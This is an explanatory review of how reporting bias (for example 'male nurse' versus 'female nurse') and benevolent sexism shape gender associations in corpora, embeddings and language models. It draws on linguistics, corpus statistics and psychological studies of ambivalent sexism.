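# Reporting bias and benevolent sexism as sources of gender stereotypes in the text that trains language models

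## Background: two habits of writing and how models learn from them

Programs that process language learn what words mean from text people have written, and they also learn associations between gender and jobs, traits and roles. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) remarked on how such associations get into writing and why they matter.

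The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback", although nearly all quarterbacks in American football are men. Anyone who inferred the gender of jobs by counting such phrases would wrongly conclude that nurses are more likely to be male than quarterbacks are. Linking women with any word, even a flattering one such as "attractive", can also lead to discrimination against them if it weakens their link with a word such as "professional".

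The nurse example is a case of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses word counts to show that this gap can be very large. It gives the example that people write "a blue pencil" but hardly ever "a yellow pencil", because readers expect pencils to be yellow. "Blue pencil" and "male nurse" are marked descriptions, which state an attribute, while the unmarked "pencil" and "nurse" leave the reader to assume it. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) points to a social side of the same habit, in which writing "politician" for a man and "female politician" for a woman makes the man the norm without anyone having to say so.

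In 1996, the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske used the term "benevolent sexism" for attitudes that praise or protect women while casting them as dependent, delicate or suited to limited roles. Its counterpart, hostile sexism, covers openly negative attitudes to women, especially those seen as challenging men's authority. *Gender Bias in Text* (Doughman, Khreich and colleagues, 2021) gives "Women are incompetent at work" as an example of hostile sexism and "I am not exploiting women: I love, protect, and care for them" as an example of benevolent sexism. A program that searched only for insults would miss the second example.

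### From a corpus to a model

A corpus is a large collection of text used to study language or train a model. The corpus for the 2016 paper consisted of Google News articles. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, gives its size as about 100 billion words.

The simplest way to get something like a word's meaning from a corpus is to count the other words that occur near it, within perhaps four words on either side. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives some counts from Wikipedia: "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, near "strawberry" 60 times and near "digital" 5 times.

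Raw counts favour common words, so researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would give:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all counted pairs in which words *w* and *c* occur together. The bottom is the share that chance would produce if the two words were unrelated. A PMI of 0 means chance level, 1 means twice chance and −1 means half. An older version of the textbook chapter, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, calculates PMI from a small table of Wikipedia counts. "Information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times, but their PMI is only 0.09, about 7% above chance, because both words are frequent. The PMI of "cherry" and "pie", which occur together 442 times, is 4.38, roughly 21 times chance. A known weakness of PMI is that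 very rare words tend to get very high scores.

PMI corrects for how common the words are. It does nothing about reporting bias, as a little algebra shows. Subtract the score for "female" from the score for "male" and the frequency of "nurse" cancels out:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{male},\text{nurse})-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{female},\text{nurse})=\log_2\frac{P(\text{male},\text{nurse})}{P(\text{female},\text{nurse})}-\log_2\frac{P(\text{male})}{P(\text{female})}$$

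Suppose "male nurse" appeared four times as often as "female nurse", and "male" and "female" were equally common overall. The difference would be 2 in favour of "male", and nursing would still look like a male job.

Counts and PMI both measure first-order association, which links words that occur near each other, like "wrote" and "book". Second-order association links words that occur near similar words, even if they rarely appear together. "Wrote" and "said" are linked this way, as are "cherry" and "strawberry", which both appear near "pie" and "sugar".

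Second-order association matters for the next step, the word embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words around it, so that similar words get similar lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied embeddings made by a program called word2vec, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. In the version of word2vec that the textbook describes, every word starts with random numbers. When the program processes "apricot jam", it shifts the numbers for "apricot" a little towards those for "jam" and away from those for a few randomly chosen words, such as "Tolstoy". It repeats this across the whole corpus. Jurafsky and Martin note that this procedure is closely related mathematically to a table of PMI scores with the negative ones set to zero, so anything that distorts the counts can also distort the embedding.

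To compare two embeddings, researchers usually take their cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists (the length being the square root of the sum of the squared entries):

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words from looking similar to everything. The same formula works on plain counts. With only "pie", "data" and "computer" as neighbours, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". A difference between a word's cosine with "woman" and its cosine with "man" suggests gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "nurse" lying close to "woman" is not evidence of bias by itself, since "nurse" is also fairly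 close to "man", as all three are words for people.

"Nurse" still lies closer to the female words in their embedding, despite the many mentions of male nurses. Their explanation is that embeddings rest on second-order association and so can sometimes get around reporting bias. That is plausible, but it may not be the full explanation. The group's workshop paper gives a first-order account of much the same effect: if "mother" and "nurse" often occur together, their embeddings become more alike. English also makes writers choose a pronoun when they refer back to a person. Someone who would never write "female nurse" may well write "the nurse said she", and a count of "she" near "nurse" would pick that up without an embedding. The discrepancy may therefore depend partly on which gender words one counts.

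A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In an example from a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. Some related models, such as BERT, fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. All of these systems use embeddings, though in the newer ones a word's numbers change with the sentence it appears in. During training, the model predicts each word of a huge corpus, largely web pages, and is corrected slightly after each miss. A model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he", one of the textbook's examples, might come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

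Next-word prediction also makes the remark about "attractive" and "professional" more precise. The remark is conditional, and Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test it where they made it. In an embedding, the condition need not hold, because "woman" can lie close to both words at once. But the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next word must add up to 1, so after an opening such as "She is very", any extra probability for "attractive" has to come from other words. Whether it comes from "professional" or from another word, such as "tall", has to be measured.

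The last step is the downstream classifier, a system built on an embedding or a language model that sorts text into categories. A classifier might sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or job applications into promising and unpromising. Embeddings help the classifier handle a word that is absent from its own training examples, as long as those examples include similar words. The same property could let gender associations affect the classifier's output. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the same risk in a ranking system, a hypothetical search engine that uses an embedding to find computer science students. If the embedding places computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary", and two students' web pages differ only in the name, the search engine ranks John's page above Mary's.

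### Stereotypes that match a statistic and stereotypes that distort one

Most nurses are women, so an association between "nurse" and "woman" partly reflects fact. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) checked associations in embeddings against census data, found that some follow employment, and used them to trace social change. The counts of "male nurse" and "female nurse" are a distortion because they wrongly suggest that most nurses are men. A distortion can also exaggerate a real difference. If nine in ten nurses in some country are women, a program that writes "she" for every nurse treats all of them as women. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which embeddings exaggerated gender associations in this way, relative to the text or to employment figures.

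A distorted association is a problem because it gives wrong answers. An accurate one is harder to judge, because it can be knowledge in one use and lead to unfair treatment in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that a link between "computer programmer" and "he" could capture useful statistics in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because programs might amplify stereotypes and discriminate. Their search engine example shows this risk, since even a correct figure for the share of men among programmers doesn't help an employer judge which of two otherwise identical students is better. But a model that had learned no such statistics would do badly if someone asked it what share of nurses are women.

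Benevolent sexism fits this scheme poorly. Statements such as "women need protecting" or "behind every successful man stands a good wife" mix a claim about women in general with a view of what they are for, so researchers usually cannot check them against an outside figure such as a census count, as they can with claims about jobs. Instead, they have to compare how texts or models describe women and men.

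Stańczak and Augenstein surveyed 304 papers on gender bias in language technology and found that most treat gender as two categories and that most cover only English or a few other widely studied languages. Findings about "he" and "she" in English may not apply to languages in which most nouns have a grammatical gender.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A statement such as "language models are sexist because the internet is" contains three claims: the text has a sexist pattern, the model has the same pattern, and the model has it because of the text. People often treat these as one claim, partly because the third seems to follow from the first two.

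The nurse example shows that phrase counts in a text can differ from the associations in an embedding. In the text, "nurse" goes with "male" more often than with "female", but in the embedding it lies closer to the female words. A researcher who had looked at only one of these would have guessed wrongly about the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew an inference from the model back to the text when they wrote that the analogies their embedding generated "spell out the bias implicit in the data".

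Even when a model's stereotypes match those in its training text, the text may not be the only cause. Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish bias that exists before a system does from bias that arises in its technical design, and a learning method that exaggerates small differences would be an example of the second. The word2vec method can also give different results on the same corpus by chance, because it starts from random numbers, and a few documents can shift the results noticeably. Current language models, after learning to predict words in web text, are trained further on sample instructions and answers, on human or automated judgments of which reply is better, and on problems with checkable solutions. If such a model describes women as warm and men as capable, the cause may be the web text, the people who rated the replies, or both.

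The causal claim needs other evidence. Researchers can change the text, retrain the model and see whether the pattern changes, or they can trace a model's behaviour back to particular documents. Bolukbasi and colleagues found much the same ranking of occupations in a second embedding, trained with a different program on web pages instead of news. This makes a quirk of word2vec an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which features of the writing were responsible. They could not retrain on altered text because the Google News corpus was not public, as they noted in the workshop paper, so they could only adjust the finished embedding.

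## Theory: what writers leave unsaid and what that predicts about gender

The usual explanation for the phrase "male nurse" comes from a theory about conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described talk as a joint activity with a purpose both parties recognise, and listed maxims they expect each other to follow. Under the two maxims of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Grice compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

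Leaving out the obvious follows from Grice's maxim against saying too much, though he had doubts about that maxim. He wrote that excess detail might only waste time, and that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already rule it out. But he also saw that excess can mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Nobody has accused the friend of dishonesty, but the hearer has to work out why prison came up. "A male nurse took my temperature" prompts a similar but milder search. The most likely reason for mentioning that the nurse was a man is that the writer didn't expect it, or thought the reader wouldn't.

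Green's review of *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), by the linguist Stephen Levinson, quotes the rules of thumb that Levinson thinks hearers use to fill in what speakers leave out. The most relevant here is "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." A hearer who is told that a blue pyramid is on a red cube pictures an ordinary pyramid resting directly on the cube. Its counterpart is "Marked message indicates marked situation." If the speaker says that the cube "supports" a "cuboid block", the hearer suspects that the block isn't quite a cube or isn't sitting squarely. When the two rules conflict, the inference from the odd wording takes precedence.

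Levinson's rule adds to Grice's maxim that readers fill in what a writer omits with what they consider typical. If a writer doesn't mention a nurse's gender, readers who think of nurses as women will picture a woman, though they can easily drop that assumption if the next sentence mentions "his" watch.

Scholars still disagree about whether such default meanings exist as a separate kind of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*. Levinson holds that they can arise from a word or phrase before the hearer has heard the whole sentence. Others hold that hearers infer them from context each time. On either view, the human reader pictures a woman. The dispute could matter more for a program, which might learn a default from the words that usually surround "nurse" but still be unable to reason about why a writer added "male".

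In *Introducing MARB*, which presents a dataset for testing language models, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) combine ideas from Grice and Levinson in a simple model of markedness. They start from two photo captions, one calling a white girl "a little girl" and the other calling an Asian girl "an Asian girl", and take the difference as a sign that white was the default for whoever wrote the captions. In their model, "a girl" fits both children, and only the longer phrase specifies which one is meant. The same applies to nurses, which makes it hard to count them by gender. A corpus shows a nurse's gender only if the writer marked it or if a name, a pronoun or some other clue reveals it.

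### How far text departs from the world

Gordon and Van Durme studied programs that collect common knowledge by counting how often a claim appears in text. These programs treat more frequent claims as more likely to be true, which sometimes works. For example, Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes", learned 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and only 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth.

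How often text mentions something often doesn't match how often it happens. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. If these counts matched real frequencies, people would murder nearly four times as often as they breathe and be late about fifteen times as often as they are on time. Phrases such as "his head" or "my head" are about a thousand times as common as the same phrases with "gallbladder", though nearly everyone has both.

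These counts are crude. "Was late" presumably also matches "it was late", which has nothing to do with punctuality. Knext avoids this problem because its claims have a person as the subject, and its figures are even more lopsided. It extracted the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times and the claim that a person may be on time 14 times. But Knext reverses the order of murder and breathing, with 16,890 claims about murder and 41,215 about breathing. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this at least partly to a filter that discards claims about murder that don't include a victim. So the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the counting method.

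The comparison of crashes is more reliable because it can be checked against an outside figure. The last column below shows the number of mentions per crash.

| Type of crash | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the ratios themselves mean little, but the contrast between them is too large for that to explain. Mile for mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, yet people wrote about motorcycle crashes less than half as often as plane crashes.

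Gordon and Van Durme trace the gap to two pressures on writers. The first, from Grice, is to be informative to people who share the writer's knowledge of the world. The second is to be interesting, which they regard as more a psychological or social pressure than a linguistic one. They draw five hypotheses from these pressures.

The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. They mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. They don't report that they owned a book after paying for it. Similarly, they have less reason to state a fact that another fact already suggests. A writer who has called someone a Canadian citizen has little need to add that the person was born in Canada, but may well specify "an Egyptian-born Canadian".

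The more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire gives the number of people killed but not the number of chipmunks. "Brown hair" appears 594,997 times in the web text and "red hair" 382,989 times, so writers often mention even an ordinary hair colour. Surprise also plays a part, since writers mention red hair far more often than its rarity would suggest.

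Conversely, people leave out unusual facts if they are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone writes about it.

Reporting bias varies with the kind of writing. The sports pages over-report matches, while the *Wall Street Journal* over-reports other things. In the lecture slides *Bias in Text*, Rudinger (2017) adds that writers assume different audiences know different things.

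Finally, some knowledge rarely appears in text. Nobody needs to write that solid objects persist, or that one object can't be in two places at once, because people learn such things before they can talk.

Gordon and Van Durme proposed these ideas to prompt further work and did not test them one by one. Taken together, the ideas are hard to refute, because if writers often mention something everyone expects, they can be said to value it, and if they seldom mention something rare, it can be called trivial. Testing the ideas requires separate measures of what people expect and what they value, neither taken from the text itself. For jobs, employment statistics can roughly stand in for what people expect, but there is no comparable measure of what they value.

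### Three predictions about gender

On the surprise account, writers mention a person's gender mainly when it is unexpected for the job, so they write "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but seldom "male carpenter" or "female nurse". This applies equally to men and women.

The male-default account assumes that people picture a man when they hear "person", and think of women as the ones who have a gender. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, trace this idea through social psychology and gender studies as far back as 1911. They reason that if people associate gender with women, a job done mostly by women will bring gender to mind, and writers will mention gender more often when writing about that job, whatever the worker's gender. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez similarly suggest that being a woman may itself be a marked attribute, which would help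 explain why writers mention women's race more often than men's.

Both accounts can explain the familiar examples. Writers could specify "female carpenter" because a woman in the job is surprising or because she departs from the default person. They could specify "male nurse" because a man in the job is surprising or because nursing makes people think about gender. The accounts make different predictions about "female nurse" and "male carpenter". On the surprise account, the two phrases are equally redundant, so writers should use both very rarely, relative to the number of women nurses and men carpenters they write about. On the male-default account, "female nurse" should be noticeably more frequent than "male carpenter" by that measure. Ju and colleagues ran a broader test of the two accounts on Reddit and Wikipedia, and the results favoured the male-default account.

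The interest account comes from Gordon and Van Durme's hypothesis about value, which is that writers report what they care about even when it is unsurprising, such as a person's brown hair. If many writers care more about how women look than about how men look, they will keep mentioning that a woman is beautiful, even where every reader would have assumed it. This is an inference, since Gordon and Van Durme do not apply their hypothesis to women's looks. If it holds, it connects reporting bias to benevolent sexism, because the remarks would be favourable and each might be true, but the corpus as a whole would still give the impression that looks are what matters about women.

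The interest and surprise accounts can also lead to opposite interpretations of the same words. Suppose writers describe female engineers as "competent" more often than male engineers. The interest account implies that the writers value competence in women, while the surprise account implies that they didn't expect it. Counting compliments can't show which account is right.

### A worked example

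Suppose that writers mention 900 nurses who are women and 100 who are men, and that they add a gender word for 1% of the women and 30% of the men. The text then contains "female nurse" 9 times and "male nurse" 30 times. Anyone who counted only these phrases would conclude that 30 nurses in 39, or 77%, are men.

Now suppose the writer goes on to use "she" or "he" for half of the female nurses and half of the male nurses. That makes 450 nurses with "she" and 50 with "he", or 90% women, which matches the true share.

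In general, let *W* and *M* be the numbers of women and men whom writers mention, and let *r* be the marking rate, the share of each group for whom they add a gender word. Then

$$\frac{\text{count of ``male nurse''}}{\text{count of ``female nurse''}}=\frac{r_M}{r_W}\times\frac{M}{W}$$

The phrase count reverses the true majority when this ratio is above 1, that is, when

$$\frac{r_M}{r_W}>\frac{W}{M}$$

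The count reverses only if the ratio of the marking rates exceeds the ratio of women to men. Here the marking rates differ by a factor of 30 and women outnumber men by 9 to 1, so the count reverses. Reversal is harder in more lopsided jobs. In a job where 98% of workers are men, writers would have to mark the women more than 49 times as often as the men.

A larger corpus doesn't help. If writers kept the same habits, the phrases would still make nurses look 77% male, even in a corpus with a million nurses. Switching to PMI doesn't help either, because it leaves reporting bias in place.

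The example also shows why phrase counts can't test the surprise account by themselves. The same 9 and 30 would result if half the nurses were men and writers marked 1.8% of the women and 6% of the men. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many men and women there were to mark, which the text doesn't show. Ju and colleagues took the proportions from US labour statistics, but they point out that the people in a corpus may not resemble the workforce. Authors, for instance, are far more prominent in Wikipedia than in employment figures.

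The pronoun count is right only because the example assumes that writers mention men and women in proportion to their real numbers and are equally likely to use a pronoun for either. Real text can violate both assumptions. Ju and colleagues note that Wikipedia is skewed towards men. A pronoun count there would have the same skew.

### The puzzle

If writers point out exceptions to gender stereotypes, the phrases they use make text look less stereotyped than the world, and sometimes even reverse the stereotype. But critics of sexist language models complain that the models are too stereotyped. How could reporting bias be a source of those stereotypes?

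The stereotype may get into a model through pronouns, names and words such as "mother", while marked phrases weakly counteract it. In the invented example, adding the phrases to the pronouns gives 459 female cues and 80 male ones, or 85% female, which is below the true 90%. If this is what happens, reporting bias dilutes the stereotypes about jobs rather than creating them, and a corpus without it would look more stereotyped.

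Marking exceptions may also reinforce the rule. *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019), a review of psychological research, treats "female surgeon" and "male nurse" as subtypes. People can set these exceptions apart and keep their general idea of surgeons and nurses. Gordon and Van Durme make a related point about what they call implicit denials. A sentence about a tree with no branches suggests that trees usually have them. Some denials are less informative, they add, since a blue pencil shows only that pencils are not always blue. Denials about gender are more informative because most writers assume two options, so if nurses are not usually men, they must usually be women.

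Something similar could happen in a program that can't process denial. Removing the 30 marked men and 9 marked women from the invented thousand leaves 891 women and 70 men whom writers call simply "nurse". That group is 93% women, slightly more than the true share. If writers marked every man, the plain word would refer only to women. This can affect a model only if it treats "male nurse" as different from "nurse". A simple count of the words near "nurse" wouldn't do that, but a language model that processes whole sentences might. Researchers have mostly used the colours of everyday objects to test whether models can recover what writers leave out.

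The answer may also differ between jobs and traits. Beukeboom and Burgers report that when people talk about someone they have labelled as a group member, they generally talk more about information that fits the stereotype than information that contradicts it, which runs against the surprise account. One reason is that shared assumptions rarely start arguments, so repeating them helps people get along. The pattern weakens or reverses when speakers mainly want to inform, so encyclopedia writers might behave as Grice would predict while forum users repeat what everyone already thinks.

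Reports of exceptions to a stereotype can still repeat it. In an example from the same review, people who expect garbage men to be stupid tend to describe a clever one as "not stupid" instead of "smart". A reader takes this as a kind of praise, but a program that counts neighbouring words would record "stupid" next to "garbage man". Beukeboom and Burgers found the same tendency with irony, where the text also contains the stereotyped word although the fact reported goes against it.

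The male-default account makes the puzzle smaller, because it concerns a stereotype about who counts as a person. If writers say "a scientist" for a man and "a female scientist" for a woman, the plain word "scientist" appears mostly in text about men, as do "person" and "people". Some evidence from embeddings supports this, since "people" lies closer to "men" than to "women". The interest account removes the puzzle for looks and warmth. If writers value these traits in women, they mention them often, even when they are not unusual.

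Rudinger's slides suggest a last possibility, because they treat reporting bias and human bias as separate obstacles to learning about the world from text. A writer who believes that women are gentler than men, and says so, is reporting that belief in full, so correcting for what writers leave unsaid would not remove the stereotype. In practice, this case may be hard to distinguish from the interest account, under which writers might think men just as gentle but not bother to mention it. Both would produce much the same text, so telling them apart would require asking the writers, or people like them, what they believe.

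## Surveys and experiments with people: what benevolent sexism is and does

In a 1994 review of research on attitudes toward women, Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic concluded that people tend to rate women more favourably than men. Psychologists call this the women-are-wonderful effect. Barreto and Doyle write in *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context* (2022) that the praise is mostly for warmth. People describe women as sociable and nice, while they describe men as bright and capable, the qualities that bring status and power.

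An overall rating can hide this split. Suppose people rate women 6 out of 7 for warmth and 4.5 for competence, and rate men 4.5 and 5.5. Women have the higher average, 5.25 to 5, but an employer who looked only at competence would still pick the men.

The stereotype that women are less competent than men has weakened, at least in the United States. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly et al., 2020) pooled 16 national opinion polls from 1946 to 2018. Over that time, more people came to say that men and women are equally competent, and women's lead on warmth grew. Men kept their lead on traits such as ambition and courage. Text may lag behind the polls, since a corpus can include writing from any of those decades.

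Women and men can also receive similar praise under different standards. Barreto and Doyle report that benevolent sexism is associated with a lower standard for women's competence at work, so a woman may be rated well compared with other women but not compared with men. Female employees often receive plenty of praise but few promotions or raises. If writers call female engineers "competent" more often than male ones, a lower standard is another possible reason, besides surprise and the value writers place on competence.

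### The theory and its questionnaire

Favourable ratings of women were awkward for psychologists who thought of prejudice as dislike. Glick and Fiske proposed in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996) that sexism is ambivalent because men hold more power than women in most societies but also depend on them as partners and as mothers of their children. In their theory, power produces hostility towards women who challenge it, and dependence produces affection for women who don't. "Benevolent" describes how the attitude feels to the person who holds it, not whether it benefits women.

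Each form has three parts, which Glick and Fiske compare in *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997). The last column gives an item from the questionnaire for each benevolent part.

| Part | Hostile form | Benevolent form | Benevolent item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Men should control women | Men should protect and provide for women | "Women should be cherished and protected by men." |
| Gender differentiation | Women are less fit for power | Women are purer and more caring than men | "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess." |
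| Heterosexual relations | Women use sex to control men | A man is incomplete without a woman's love | "Every man ought to have a woman whom he adores." |

The full inventory has 22 statements, 11 hostile (for example, "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men") and 11 benevolent. People rate each one from 0 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Researchers reverse the ratings for the few statements with the opposite wording, then average each half separately to get a hostile score and a benevolent score for each person. Four of the benevolent statements concern protection, four concern romance and three concern women's special qualities, so someone can get a high benevolent score without praising women's character much. Researchers have since given the inventory to language models and used the theory to label parliamentary speeches.

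People who score high on benevolent sexism also tend to score high on hostile sexism. Glick and Fiske argue that this is because both attitudes justify the same arrangement, in which men lead and women support them. A man can adore his wife for staying at home and resent the woman who manages his department without feeling any contradiction. Some of the correlation could also come from people who agree with most statements on a questionnaire. The correlation doesn't appear in every group, as Barreto and Doyle cite research that found no significant correlation among Black Americans.

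### Surveys across countries

Glick and colleagues (2000) gave the inventory to about 15,000 people in 19 countries. People who scored high on hostile sexism tended to attribute bad traits to women, while those who scored high on benevolent sexism tended to attribute good ones. Countries with higher average scores on either form had more gender inequality. Women rejected hostile sexism more firmly than benevolent sexism. In countries where men scored higher on hostile sexism, women endorsed benevolent sexism more, and in some countries they endorsed it more than the men did.

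Glick and Fiske call this last pattern a protection racket, in which men's hostility makes men's protection worth having. Consistent with this idea, women in an experiment by Fischer (2006) endorsed benevolent sexism more strongly after reading that men hold hostile attitudes toward women.

A much larger survey, described in Anglia Ruskin University's *Towards Gender Harmony*, took place between 2018 and 2020, mostly among undergraduates. Zawisza and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 29,518 people in 62 countries, using six items from the inventory. They again found that the two forms of sexism correlate across countries, that both correlate with gender inequality, and that women endorse benevolent sexism more where men score higher on hostile sexism. In countries with higher benevolent scores, fewer women had paid jobs, and people were more accepting of violence by intimate partners.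 The gap between women's and men's housework was also larger in those countries, but it was not linked to hostile sexism.

The six-item version measures benevolent sexism less well than hostile sexism because it has only three statements to cover benevolent sexism's three parts. The national averages of the two forms are also so closely correlated that Zawisza and colleagues had to analyse them separately, which makes it hard to attribute a result to one form in particular. Average scores were lower than in the earlier surveys, by 0.57 points for hostile sexism and 0.37 for benevolent sexism, but the mix of countries had also changed.

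None of this establishes that the attitudes cause the inequality. Women might come to believe that they belong at home because they are already there. Barreto and Doyle describe a study that followed people for two years and supports this reading. Having more children predicted stronger benevolent sexism later, but benevolent sexism did not predict having more children.

Recent reviews confirm the associations but do not establish the direction of causation. According to *The development of ambivalent sexism* (2024), a 2023 systematic review by Bareket and Fiske found that hostile sexism is associated with defending male dominance, and benevolent sexism with defending traditional roles and norms of femininity. A meta-analysis by Gutierrez and Leaper (2024) found that both forms correlate with attitudes that support violence against women, among women as well as men.

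### Experiments on harm

Experiments can test causes because the researcher decides who encounters the sexism. *Insidious dangers of benevolent sexism* (Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier, 2007) reports four experiments in which women took a problem-solving test as if applying for a job, after a supposed recruiter had made benevolent, hostile or neutral remarks. In a benevolent remark, the recruiter might promise that the men on the staff would help a new woman settle in. Women did worse on the test after benevolent remarks than after hostile ones.

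The offer of help itself may have unsettled them, so in the third experiment Dardenne and colleagues also tested remarks about women's special qualities, which lowered performance too. In the fourth, the women who had heard benevolent remarks reported more intrusive thoughts about whether they were competent, and these thoughts statistically accounted for the drop in performance. The evidence for the role of these thoughts is weaker than the rest, because the experimenters controlled the remarks but only measured the thoughts. Women who identified strongly with their gender were somewhat protected against the hostile remarks but not the benevolent ones.

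*Be Too Kind to a Woman, She'll Feel Incompetent* (Dumont, Sarlet and Dardenne, 2010), a follow-up study, exposed 45 female Belgian students to benevolent, hostile or neutral comments. Benevolent comments led the women to describe and remember themselves as less competent. With about 15 women in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects. It is also a weak check on the original because the same group ran both studies.

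In *Exposure to Benevolent Sexism and Complementary Gender Stereotypes* (2005), Jost and Kay ran three experiments with 484 men and women in total, presenting them with beliefs about gender and then asking how fair they found society. Women who had just considered benevolently sexist statements, or the stereotype that women are warm and considerate, supported the status quo more than women in the control groups did. In the third experiment, the stereotype of men as assertive and capable had a similar effect on both sexes, but only if the experimenters had presented women's qualities as higher in status.

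Jost and Kay argue that complementary stereotypes make inequality look balanced, because each sex seems to have its own advantage, such as ability for men and kindness for women. Becker and Wright (2011) found that benevolent sexism reduced women's willingness to act together against inequality, while hostile sexism increased it. A few sentences were enough to change people's responses in these experiments, so text with many such sentences could plausibly affect its readers. Its effect on a language model is a separate question, because a model has no place in society to judge as fair or unfair.

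Benevolent sexism is also hard to recognise. Barreto and Ellemers (2005), in *The burden of benevolent sexism*, told 235 men and women about a group said to hold either hostile or benevolent sexist views. Participants were less likely to see the benevolent group as sexist. This could make the attitude harder to change, and a post from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) notes that hostile sexism may respond better to attempts to change it. People asked to mark the sexist sentences in a text may also miss benevolent sexism if they aren't first told what to look for.

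### The dispute over the label

Many women like men who count as sexist under this theory. The usual explanation was that these women enjoy the flattery and don't notice the harm. Gul and Kupfer (2019), in *Benevolent Sexism and Mate Preferences*, tested this in five studies with 782 women. Each woman read about and rated a man with benevolently sexist attitudes or behavior, a more egalitarian man, or both.

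The table gives the effects as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with the difference between the two men, setting aside other factors in the design. In every row, women found the benevolent man more attractive.

| Study | Women | What they read about | Effect on attractiveness | Effect on seeming patronising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 233 | Attitudes | 0.24 | 0.16 |
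| 1b | 178 | Attitudes, reworded | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 2a | 114 | Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 2b | 104 | Behaviour, reworded | 0.45 | no significant difference |
| 3 | 153 | Attitudes | 0.04 | 0.29 |

In four of the studies, women also found the benevolent man more patronising and undermining but still preferred him. Gul and Kupfer argue that they saw him as more willing to protect, provide and commit. In Study 1a, even the more feminist women rated him higher as a romantic partner (4.76 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale). These women showed no clear preference when the man was only a colleague.

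The size of the preference varies greatly, however. In Study 1a, the egalitarian man's views were partly denials, such as that people can be happy without romance, so readers could have thought he didn't want a relationship. Study 1b softened the wording and made clear that both men were interested, and the effect on attractiveness fell from 0.24 to 0.03. The women in Study 1b were also older, but Study 3, which used students again and also stressed that both men wanted a serious relationship, found an effect of only 0.04. Study 1b replicated the direction of the first study's results but not their size, although Gul and Kupfer describe it as a full replication.

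The preference for benevolent behaviour was more robust than the preference for benevolent beliefs. The man in those studies offered his coat, carried heavy boxes, opened doors and helped with a computer program. Each woman judged both men, which tends to produce larger effects, but Study 3 used the same design. So the women liked the courteous acts a good deal and the beliefs only slightly. When the egalitarian man's behaviour seemed fair instead of unhelpful, they no longer found the courteous man clearly more patronising.

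This gives some support to critics who say that courtesy is being mislabeled as prejudice. In an interview with PsyPost (2018), Gul and Kupfer argued that ordinary people reserve the word "sexism" for deliberate attempts to undermine women, while academics often apply it to anything that leaves women worse off. Benevolent sexism can also benefit women. Barreto and Doyle attribute some of the shorter prison sentences that judges give women to the belief that women are weaker, and report that women who endorse benevolent sexism are more satisfied with their lives.

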